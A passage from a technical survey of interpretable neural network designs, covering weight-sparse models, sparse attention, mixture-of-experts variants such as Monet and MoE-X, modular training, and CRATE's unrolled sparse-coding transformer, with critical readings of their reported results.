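The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only on tokens where the function fires reduces that increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only on the other tokens reduces the increase to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function may fire on at most half of all tokens, and one that fires on a random half scores about 0.5.

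Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled non-zero weights from the MLP layers of four models. They scored each weight's best function on the text it came from, on new text, and on ten more samples of new text. The last column counts only weights whose average score over the ten samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
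| Drori, sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of explainable weights about sixfold. Replacing Gemini with other language models changed the percentages by up to 30 points but not the ranking of the four models.

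Still, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models have no reliable description. Some may need a richer description, because the functions can test for particular tokens but not for meanings such as "refers to a person". One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens.

The comparison also favours sparse models because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so each weight has a smaller effect that is harder to measure. Even if its single weights score low, a dense model might still be interpretable in some other set of units. A description can also predict when a weight matters without explaining what the weight contributes.

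Describing individual weights can still correct a description of a neuron. One neuron in the Python model appears to detect digits, but different weights among its nine input weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

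For the second option, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connect the two with *bridges*. Before each attention and MLP sublayer, an encoder maps the dense model's activation vector to the sparse model's, and a decoder maps back. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the activations of another working network.

The researchers train for accurate translation between the two models. They also run mixtures that begin in one model and finish in the other, and train them to predict the same next tokens as the dense model. Because a dense model with L sublayers allows 2ᴸ mixtures, they train only on those that switch models once.

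The researchers tested the bridges by changing a channel in the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they sent this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers picked both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary. The tests show that an interpretable change in the sparse model can produce the intended change in the dense model, but this could happen even if the dense model used a different circuit from the sparse one.

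### Sparse attention added after training

Attention is easier to thin out in a model that is already trained. Each pair of tokens that an attention head connects is an edge. The usual softmax gives every earlier token some weight, however small, so no edge ever disappears completely. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put a gate on each edge:

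Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and 0 otherwise.

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key vectors that the head already computes for the two tokens, and the sigmoid function σ turns their inner product into a probability. The head multiplies its usual attention weight by Aᵢⱼ, so when the gate is closed, token i receives nothing from token j through that head. The rest of the head is unchanged, so it can use the pretrained weights without modification.

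Fine-tuning then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the loss on text stays at or below a target τ:

objective = expected open gates + λ(loss − τ).

The procedure lowers λ while the loss is below the target, which gives priority to closing gates, and raises it when the loss exceeds the target, which gives priority to prediction. Unlike a TopK rule, it doesn't require choosing in advance how many edges each token needs.

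| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Edges left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. For OLMo, the target allows the typical probability of the correct token to fall by about 4%, although Draye and colleagues write that the models retain their original loss. The GPT-2 texts were only 64 tokens long, and a head used fewer than ten edges per text. Longer texts may need additional connections.

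Draye and colleagues searched for circuits by replacing the activations of attention heads and MLPs and looking for the smallest set of these components that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The drop in heads is the more informative result, since the training minimised edges. On a letter-sequence copying task, the remaining heads in GPT-2 had a pattern already known from copying circuits in other models.

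Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how transcoder latents influence one another across tokens. In an ordinary model, dozens of attention heads can carry a single influence. With few open attention edges, an analyst can identify the heads responsible. However, these circuits belong to the fine-tuned model. The original may have solved the same task differently, even though Draye and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned model to match its predictions.

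### What sparsity costs

If superposition is efficient, a network that cannot use it should be less capable for its size. The SoLU models without normalisation fit this expectation. So does Gao and colleagues' finding that setting more weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse.

The trade-off between capability and readability improves with scale, though. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. The wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

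This answers the claim that a readable network must be weak, but such a network may still need much more computation than a dense one. Doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 raises the number of entries in a square weight matrix from 4.2 million to 16.8 million, and current training methods process all of them, including the zeros. Better software could avoid some of this computation, but Gao and colleagues expect that networks with scattered zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they rule out training frontier models this way. They have also not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Longer training doesn't solve this problem, since it improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

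Weight sparsity does not remove superposition entirely either. On harder tasks, a concept was often still spread over several nodes that also served other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any network, or that their models, with thousands of units per layer, are too narrow compared with SAEs that have millions.

Sparse attention limits which tokens exchange information, but as many features share each activation vector as before. The small loss in performance therefore suggests that many attention edges are redundant, but not that the model could do without superposition.

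Dense models may also be more readable than these designs imply. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE latents. If so, some of the benefit is available without retraining. However, they compared neurons with SAE latents, not with sparse models, and Gao and colleagues found much larger circuits in dense models than in sparse ones.

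Gao and colleagues want to scale sparse models up to GPT-3's ability and look for patterns in them that recur in larger dense models. The same tokens tend to be hard to predict for both sparse and dense models, with about as much agreement as between two dense models trained with different seeds. This is weak evidence for shared circuits, because some tokens are hard for any model. To reduce the compute needed, they also suggest combining sparse weights with sparse experts, so that each input uses only part of the network.

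## Networks divided into experts and modules

Many large language models already use sparse experts, mainly to save compute. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP sublayer with several smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score, keeps the k highest and turns them into weights ωⱼ with a softmax. The layer's output is

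y = Σⱼ ωⱼ fⱼ(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the model does not run the other two. The model can therefore store many more parameters than it uses on any one token.

### Why an expert might match a concept

An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends it. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes this as implicit clustering, in which similar tokens go to the same expert, which specialises in them. An expert can also perform a whole computation, whereas a neuron can only add more or less of one fixed direction.

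Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, give another reason by rewriting the layer as a single wide MLP. Eight experts with 2,048 neurons each have 16,384 in total, and when two experts are active, at least 12,288 of those are zero. The width reduces the need for superposition, and the sparse activity reduces interference between concepts that do share neurons.

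Eight experts are far too few for each concept to have its own. The neurons inside a chosen expert are usually as densely active as those in any other MLP, and the router learns only to improve predictions. Designers also tend to add a loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, which may split a common concept between several experts and make rare concepts share an expert.

*MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) found no experts specialised by academic subject in OLMoE, an open model that uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters at a time. An expert counted as specialised if its routing probability for one of 14 subjects was at least twice as high as for any other.

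The neurons inside the experts may be more specific. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports on probes that recognise a concept from only a few neurons. A single neuron was often nearly enough for the best score in mixture-of-experts models, but often did poorly in dense models. An expert can therefore cover many subjects even if its neurons are narrow.

### Monet's quarter of a million experts

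Monet, the design of Park, Ahn and colleagues, has 262,144 experts in every layer. Separate experts in such numbers would take too much memory. In a model with activation vectors of 2,048 entries, a million experts of one neuron each would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Monet instead stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and builds each expert from a pair:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ.

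In this "horizontal" version, the halves are an expert's input and output weights. A "vertical" version divides each expert's neurons into a left and a right group. Either way, the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the results, so it cannot select experts independently. If it selects experts (3, 7) and (5, 9), it must also select (3, 9) and (5, 7), whether or not they suit the token. Monet runs several such routers in parallel, but each has this restriction.

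The researchers trained Monet models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, alongside dense models with the LLaMA architecture. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters (dense, Monet) | Dense | Monet, horizontal | Monet, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million, 850 million | 46.3% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion, 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 46.3% | 47.8% |
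| 3.8 billion, 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 50.3% | 51.1% |

The vertical version scores at most a point lower than its dense counterpart, although it also has slightly more parameters. With five examples in the prompt, the gap at the largest size widens to 1.7 points. Replacing the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B with SAE reconstructions lowered its average score much more, from 57.1% to 47.3%.

Some of Monet's experts respond to recognisable topics, such as US states or chemical compounds. Park, Ahn and colleagues also contrast an expert for "Bay" as in "Bay Area" with one for "Bay" as in "Bayesian". But in seven of the ten strongest examples they show for the "Bay Area" expert, it responds to the word "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". This expert's concept may be closer to regional organisations than to bays.

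Deleting experts is a better test. When the researchers removed the experts specialised in a subject, accuracy on that subject in the MMLU benchmark fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points, with an average of 2.7, and accuracy on other subjects usually changed less. Models of this size answer only about 35% of the four-choice questions correctly, ten points above chance, so 2.7 points is a sizeable part of that margin. The same procedure on a dense model reduced accuracy on other subjects more, but it also removed about 6% of the neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts.

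The clearest result comes from a version trained on computer code. Deleting its Python experts lowered the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average drop of 1.1 points in five other programming languages. Deleting experts associated with toxic text was less effective. Removing the 4.1% of the model's experts most correlated with toxicity lowered the probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, with no loss on the benchmarks.

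People supplied the subjects and languages for these tests only after training. The designers had fixed the number of halves and how they combine, and training determined what each half does. No part of the division came from an earlier network.

### Routing by expected sparsity

In MoE-X, Yang and colleagues keep the number of experts at eight and make the neuron activations inside each expert sparse. The experts use ReLU instead of GELU, which cut the average number of active neurons in a chess model from about 4,091 to 166. The router also favours experts that are likely to have few active neurons for a given token.

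Counting those neurons exactly would mean running every expert. The router instead treats the inputs to an expert's D neurons as draws from a normal distribution, with a mean μ and standard deviation s that depend on the token. The expected number of active neurons is then

D × Φ(μ/s),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal value is below a. An expert with 2,048 neurons and μ/s = −1 should have about 325 active, and one with μ/s = 0 should have 1,024, so the router prefers the first. Its scores tracked the true counts closely, with a correlation stronger than −0.95. But an expert may have few active neurons either because it recognises the token precisely or because it has little to contribute.

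The board position in a chess game is known, so neurons can be checked against it. The researchers trained eight-layer models on the written moves of 16 million games and tested whether single neurons matched facts about the board. Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for each fact, averaged over the facts. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

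| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| ReLU experts, ordinary router | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts achieve nearly all of the gain in coverage. Most of the further gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU, and the special router adds only 0.011. Prediction losses are almost identical, at 0.213 for the dense model and 0.211 for MoE-X.

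Both versions of Monet scored below the dense model, as did SoLU. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's linked routing scores prevent its experts from working independently. Their test used small chess models, so it doesn't overturn the deletion results, but it shows that having many experts doesn't guarantee readable units.

The ordinary experts and MoE-X also had four times as many neurons in total as the dense model, so a search for the best neuron had more candidates. Width also helps without experts. In a separate experiment, a dense chess model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE on a model with 2,048.

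The larger of two MoE-X models trained on ordinary text uses 555 million parameters per token. Its perplexity on web text was 14.8, compared with 15.4 for ordinary experts and 17.2 for a dense model. The dense model has only 354 million parameters, so size explains part of the gap between them. To test interpretability, Llama 3.1 70B described 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages activated them. On this test, the smaller MoE-X did about as well as an SAE on GPT-2 Small, and the larger one did better. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights can also score well on such tests, so the chess results are more informative.

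In the chess experiments, MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model. This method, called upcycling, copies the same MLP into every expert, so the differences between experts arose in later training and don't correspond to groups of neurons in the dense model.

### Experts of a single neuron

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks each expert to one neuron and removes its non-linear function. A router picks eight neurons at a time in each of several parallel channels. Once the router has chosen them, the layer just multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, which makes the computation easier to analyse. Restoring a ReLU to each neuron raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1 in a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

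Schug compared models of up to 4 billion parameters at equal training compute and found that the design improved perplexity. The largest training run used 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of what Guide Labs used for Steerling-8B, so the advantage may not hold at the scale of current models.

The interpretability study used a much smaller, four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The neurons chosen for a token, together with their weights, form a fingerprint, and the token's neighbours are other tokens with similar fingerprints. The neighbours of "dog" included other animals, and those of the name "Max" included other names, but the neighbours of "wore" had no apparent connection with it. The interpretable unit here is a combination of experts, and a single expert may have no clear meaning.

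### Experts fitted to an existing layer

Monet, MoE-X and Schug's design are the network itself. Other mixtures imitate a layer that a network has already learned, as a transcoder does. A transcoder with k active latents can write along only k directions, which limits its accuracy when k is small. The Mixture of Decoders (MxD), from Oldfield and colleagues, gives each expert a full matrix instead:

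y ≈ Σₙ aₙWₙz, with only k of the weights aₙ above zero.

Here z is a dense list of hidden neurons like the original MLP's. To save memory, all the experts share one matrix D, and expert n multiplies the entries of Dz by its own set of numbers, one per entry. If Dz is (2, 3) and the expert's numbers are 1.5 and 0.5, its output is (3, 1.5). For GPT-2 Small, 21,490 experts need about 19 million decoder parameters this way, compared with 51 billion for separate matrices.

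The researchers fitted MxDs to four language models, the largest being Llama 3.2 3B, where a layer had 86,015 experts. At every level of sparsity tested, replacing an MLP with an MxD harmed the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder of the same size. The experts were about as interpretable as transcoder latents, judged by how well they detected known topics, such as categories of news, and steered text towards a theme.

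Accuracy with few active units is weaker evidence of interpretability for an MxD than for a transcoder, because a single expert that is always active, with all its numbers equal to 1, could reproduce the original MLP exactly without helping to explain it. The trained MxDs did learn a shared expert for a common base transformation, but the other active experts were free to handle what was particular to a token. Oldfield and colleagues report that MxDs without a shared expert are only slightly less accurate.

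Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe a similar design from Anthropic, called MOLT. Its experts are separate matrices of limited rank:

y ≈ Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx.

The function φ determines whether transform t is active and how strongly. The matrix UₜVₜ, which has a rank between 32 and 512, determines what the transform does to the token's vector. The design was meant to address a weakness of transcoders, which had represented addition as a table of separate cases, such as one latent for sums like 6 + 9. A single transform might handle many such cases at once.

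On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had a lower error at a given number of active units than transcoders trained with 1,024 times the compute. In an 18-layer model, MOLTs also responded to small changes in the input more like the original MLP. These comparisons give MOLTs an advantage, because the same number of active units doesn't mean an equally simple explanation. Ten active transforms of rank 32 can write along 320 directions, while ten transcoder latents can write along only ten.

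It is easier to tell when a transform is active than what it does. Some were active on full stops or on Spanish text, and these conditions were about as clear as those for transcoder latents. But many connections between features ran through transforms for words such as "is". A "France" transform linked a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which adds little to what the two features already show. The results are preliminary and include no measurement of how much the replacement reduces the whole model's performance.

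Barez and colleagues list MOLTs among methods for interpretability by design, but a MOLT learns to copy a layer that has already been trained. Its transforms, like an MxD's experts, may therefore reflect structure in that layer, even though the designer chooses their number and form. Monet's experts aren't trained to copy an existing layer, so they can't provide evidence of structure in one.

### From clustered weights to modular training

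Researchers can also look for modules in a trained network's connections. They treat each neuron as a point and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. Spectral clustering then seeks groups with strong links inside and weak links between them, by looking for a low normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ (links leaving a group / all links attached to its neurons).

Suppose two groups each have internal links with a total strength of 4, and the links between the groups have a total strength of 1. Each internal link counts twice because both its ends are in the group, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9, or 0.22. If the links between the groups had a total strength of 4, the n-cut would be 0.67.

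Filan, Casper and colleagues found in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) that trained networks usually divide into clusters more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. In follow-up work, the group tested whether the clusters had distinct functions. Some clusters were important to performance, and their neurons responded to similar features of the input. This is evidence of specialisation, but it doesn't identify what each cluster does.

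Filan and colleagues also trained networks to be more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy in simple MLPs. Brain-inspired modular training, which Yang and colleagues mention as an earlier way to make networks readable, uses a different penalty. Introduced by Liu, Gan and Tegmark in 2023, it gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes each connection in proportion to its strength times its length. A weight of 0.5 across a distance of 4 gets the same penalty as a weight of 2 across a distance of 1. Because longer connections are penalized more, neurons that work together tend to end up close together.

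On small problems, the modules corresponded to recognisable functions. In a network trained to compute a formula, for example, the layout could show how the formula was built from simpler parts. In a recurrent network trained on a set of cognitive tasks, neurons with similar functions ended up close together. The designers chose the space and the penalty, and the modules formed during training. But the parts of these tasks are known, so the modules are much easier to recognise than those in a language model.

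These penalties build in only modularity in general. *MoEfication* (2021), by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, comes closer to building in a particular structure. It divides the neurons in a trained language model's MLPs into groups, then treats each group as an expert and adds a router. The converted models kept over 95% of their performance while using 10–30% of the MLP parameters on each input. This suggests that the groups reflect how the neurons work together, though a group can save compute without representing a concept.

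### Neuron groups with a local learning rule

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) uses class labels to divide neurons into groups. The researchers trained three-layer modules on CLIP's image vectors and gave each category its own neurons in every layer. They used 10 categories for one set of photographs and about 300 for ImageNet.

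Each layer learns by itself, without a gradient from the layers above. It receives the sum of two image vectors and should respond strongly if both images belong to the group's category and weakly if they don't. The strength of the response, called goodness, is the average squared activation G of the group's neurons, and the loss for a layer is

−log σ(G_same − θ₁) − log σ(θ₂ − G_different),

where σ is the sigmoid function and the thresholds θ₁ and θ₂ are settings.

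In the examples shown, neurons in deeper layers responded to more abstract concepts, although nobody had specified these levels of abstraction. One neuron in the first layer responded to eggnog, one in the second to things that fasten or link, such as chains and padlocks, and one in the third to water in the background. However, the study judged this progression by visual inspection and didn't measure abstraction. It also didn't link the neurons as parents and children, as a Tree SAE does.

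The researchers measured how well single neurons could be explained. For each of 430 neurons, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a one-sentence explanation from descriptions of the 20 images that activated the neuron most strongly. Two language models judged that the explanations fitted about 83% of those images. But the researchers had selected neurons whose strongest images had similar CLIP vectors, so the figure doesn't apply to a typical neuron. It also doesn't measure whether an explanation would wrongly fit images that leave the neuron inactive.

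Tang, Qi and colleagues argue that the groups must learn distinctions within a category because they never encounter other categories. But half of every mismatched pair comes from another category, and the loss rewards the group for telling such pairs apart. The study also doesn't compare its results with those of the same three layers trained by ordinary backpropagation, so the progression may come from depth rather than the local rule. Whole image classifiers trained from scratch with the rule reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.9% and 65.9% for backpropagation.

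## Network layers derived from sparse coding

Designers add routers and sparse weights to standard layers as constraints. They can also start from an algorithm with a known goal and turn each of its steps into a layer. If the algorithm searches for a sparse code, the network performs that search as it runs, so researchers don't have to run it on the activations afterwards.

### From an algorithm to a stack of layers

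The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) finds a sparse code z for a vector x when the dictionary D is known. It repeats one step:

z′ = ReLU(z + s Dᵀ(x − Dz) − sλ).

The remainder x − Dz is the part of x that the current code doesn't rebuild. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives its inner product with each direction, and the step size s sets how far the strengths move. The step then subtracts sλ from every strength and applies the ReLU. Repeating the step minimises half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm of z.

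This example uses the earlier directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector x = (3, 4), s = 0.5, λ = 1 and an initial code of zeros.

| Step | Remainder | Inner products with the directions | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | (1, 1.5, 2) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | (0.9, 1.45, 2.1) |

In the second step, the shared direction (0.6, 0.8) gains 0.6 and loses 0.5, so it grows. The other two gain only 0.4 and 0.45, so they shrink. From step 21 on, only the shared direction is active, and its strength approaches 4.

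Twenty-one steps is a lot for three directions. Unrolling fixes a small number of steps in advance and makes each one a layer. Rearranging the formula shows why this works:

z′ = ReLU((I − sDᵀD)z + sDᵀx − sλ).

This is a matrix times the previous code, plus a matrix times x, plus a constant, followed by a ReLU. Training can replace the two fixed matrices with learned weights, so that a few layers approximate the result of many steps. Gregor and LeCun introduced this idea in 2010 as learned ISTA. Costa and colleagues cite later proofs that the error of such networks can shrink by a constant factor per layer, which is faster than ordinary ISTA usually converges. Their matching pursuit SAE unrolls a different algorithm in the same way.

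If the code starts at zero, the first layer computes ReLU(sDᵀx − sλ), which has the same form as a ReLU SAE's encoder. An ordinary SAE therefore resembles learned ISTA stopped after one layer. The later layers correct the code for overlap between directions.

### Sparse rate reduction

In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) applied unrolling to a whole transformer, which they named CRATE (coding rate transformer). They call it "white-box" because each part of a layer has a stated mathematical purpose.

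The purpose comes from a measure called the coding rate. If Z is a matrix with one column per token, its coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZᵀZ),

where α depends on the number of tokens, their dimension and the required precision. It estimates how many bits it takes to record the token vectors to that precision if they follow a Gaussian distribution. The rate is high when the tokens spread out in many directions and low when they bunch together.

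CRATE also assumes that each token lies close to one of K low-dimensional subspaces. The columns of a matrix Uₖ span subspace k, and Rᶜ(Z) is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections UₖᵀZ, with α adjusted for the smaller dimension. The sparse rate reduction, which the layers are supposed to increase, is

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. Good token vectors are therefore spread out as a whole, compact within each subspace, and sparse.

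The table shows this calculation for two tokens in a plane. The subspaces are the two axes, the precision is 0.5, and the logarithm has base 2.

| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.42 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 | 4 |

Two identical tokens score poorly because they cover only one direction. The second and third pairs have the same rate reduction, but the pair that lies along the axes scores better because it has fewer non-zero entries. Each axis is a single neuron, so the term that counts non-zero entries should make neurons readable.

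### Attention as compression

Each CRATE layer first lowers Rᶜ and then makes the tokens sparser. The exact gradient of Rᶜ requires inverting a matrix I + βMₖ for every subspace, where Mₖ contains the inner products of all pairs of tokens within subspace k and β is a constant. This is too expensive for a large network, so Yu and colleagues replace the inverse with I − βMₖ and then pass Mₖ through a softmax. Leaving out constants, the step becomes

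Z + Σₖ Uₖ(UₖᵀZ) softmax(Mₖ).

This is an attention sublayer with one head per subspace. Each head moves a token towards an average of the tokens that resemble it in that head's subspace. A single matrix, Uₖᵀ, replaces the separate query, key and value matrices of an ordinary head.

The second half of the layer takes the place of the MLP. It is a single ISTA step with a learned square dictionary D, and it uses the token vectors themselves as the starting code:

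ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ).

The step should also keep the coding rate R(Z) high, but R(Z) doesn't appear in the formula because Yu and colleagues assume that the columns of D are nearly perpendicular. Under that assumption, replacing the vectors with their codes hardly changes the coding rate.

The derivation is loose in other places too. The replacement for the inverse is accurate only when βMₖ is small. If βMₖ were a single number m, the inverse 1/(1 + m) and its replacement 1 − m would be 0.91 and 0.90 for m = 0.1, but 0.25 and −2 for m = 3. The softmax rests on a separate argument, that tokens should be updated using only similar tokens, and is not derived from the gradient. Yu and colleagues also replaced the output matrices Uₖ with a freely trained matrix because this sped up training, so a head's output no longer has to stay in that head's subspace.

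### Accuracy on images and text

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on ImageNet and compared it with ViT, the standard transformer for images. They also fine-tuned each model on CIFAR-100.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 million | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% | 82.7% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% | 83.6% |
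| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% | 81.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% | 83.2% |

On ImageNet, even CRATE-Large is slightly less accurate than ViT-Tiny, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe CRATE-Base as similar to ViT-Small, which has about as many parameters. Because CRATE uses its matrices for several purposes, it needs under 30% of the parameters of a ViT with the same width and depth, but this reduction doesn't make up for its lower accuracy on ImageNet. Pretraining on a larger set of images raised CRATE-Base's accuracy to 79.5%.

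The gap was wider when the models learned from images without labels. A linear classifier on the resulting features reached 67.4% accuracy with CRATE-Base and 75.6% with a ViT of about the same size. On text, a CRATE with 60 million parameters had a loss of 3.37, compared with 3.04 for a GPT-2 with 64 million, so CRATE typically gave the correct token a probability about 28% lower than GPT-2 did. Yu and colleagues say that they chose the simplest version of every component and weren't trying to beat heavily engineered transformers.

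Better engineering has narrowed the gap on images. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, report that Jinrui Yang and others scaled CRATE up to perform comparably to ViT. More recent work has focused on the derivation. *PRISM* (2026) uses coding rate reduction to derive a transformer as an operator that separates signal from noise, and *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) treats the unrolled layers as solving a constrained optimisation problem.

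### Neurons in a CRATE language model

Bai and Ma built CRATE language models with 1 to 12 layers to test whether the design makes neurons easier to interpret. They gave each layer a dictionary with four times as many directions as the token vector has entries, to match the width of GPT-2's MLPs. The layer computes its code in two ISTA steps starting from zero, as in the worked example, and passes on only the reconstruction Dz. Everything that continues to the next layer therefore has to go through the code, whereas in GPT-2 information can bypass the MLP's neurons through the residual stream.

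Two steps may leave the code far from its final form. Bai and Ma set both the step size and λ to 0.1. In the worked example, these settings would give (0.52, 0.70, 0.88), a code that still uses all three directions and rebuilds only about 35% of x. Training can compensate by changing the directions and their lengths. Even so, CRATE's codes had more active entries than GPT-2's MLP activations. Bai and Ma consider the comparison unfair to CRATE because CRATE's codes hold the whole token representation, while the count leaves out GPT-2's dense residual stream.

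A neuron's score is 100 times the correlation between its actual activations and those a language model predicts from a written description of the neuron. The table gives average scores for CRATE and then GPT-2 on three kinds of test passage.

| Layers | Strongest and random passages | Random passages only | Eight-token excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9, 8.8 | 4.8, 8.9 | 10.1, 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1, 4.2 | 7.0, 2.0 | 11.4, 10.2 |
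| 3 | 9.1, 3.6 | 8.4, 1.4 | 11.2, 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0, 5.4 | 6.4, 3.1 | 10.4, 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8, 6.3 | 5.1, 2.7 | 8.9, 8.7 |

CRATE scores higher in every comparison except those with a single layer. Bai and Ma emphasise a 103% relative improvement, from 3.1 to 6.4, with six layers. Both scores are very low. A correlation of 0.064 means the description is almost no help in predicting when a typical neuron fires. With 12 layers, CRATE's lead nearly disappears on two of the three tests.

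The size of the lead also depends on the model that makes the predictions. Bai and Ma repeated the first test on their smallest models with a predictor ten times as large and concluded that the ranking held. But the lead shrank from 4.6 (9.0 against 4.4) to 1.6 (8.1 against 6.5) with three layers, and from 3.4 (7.8 against 4.4) to 0.2 (7.3 against 7.1) with two. Most of the lead at two layers therefore came from using the weaker predictor.

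CRATE predicted text less well than GPT-2, with a loss of 3.46 against 3.11 for the three-layer models. A weaker model might have simpler neurons, so Bai and Ma looked at a 12-layer CRATE halfway through training. Its loss was higher than at the end of training, but its neurons were harder to explain, which suggests that poor prediction alone doesn't raise the interpretability scores. Size doesn't explain CRATE's higher scores either, because the 12-layer CRATE outscored a 6-layer GPT-2 with the same 81 million parameters.

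They also trained SAEs on the small models. On longer passages, the SAEs' latents scored about as well as GPT-2's neurons and below CRATE's. On eight-token excerpts, they scored higher than both. Adding an SAE to CRATE raised the scores on these excerpts by an average of 5.8 points per layer, compared with 6.4 for GPT-2. Bai and Ma take the smaller gain as a sign that CRATE's representation was already better. But on this test, an SAE improved on CRATE's neurons almost as much as on GPT-2's.

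CRATE has a clear advantage over an SAE for editing features. Its sparse code is part of the model, so editing it doesn't introduce the reconstruction error that comes with editing through an SAE.

### Whether trained layers pursue the objective

Sparse rate reduction determines the form of CRATE's layers, but it isn't in the training loss. Training adjusts the subspaces and dictionaries to predict labels or tokens, and nothing penalises a layer that stops compressing.

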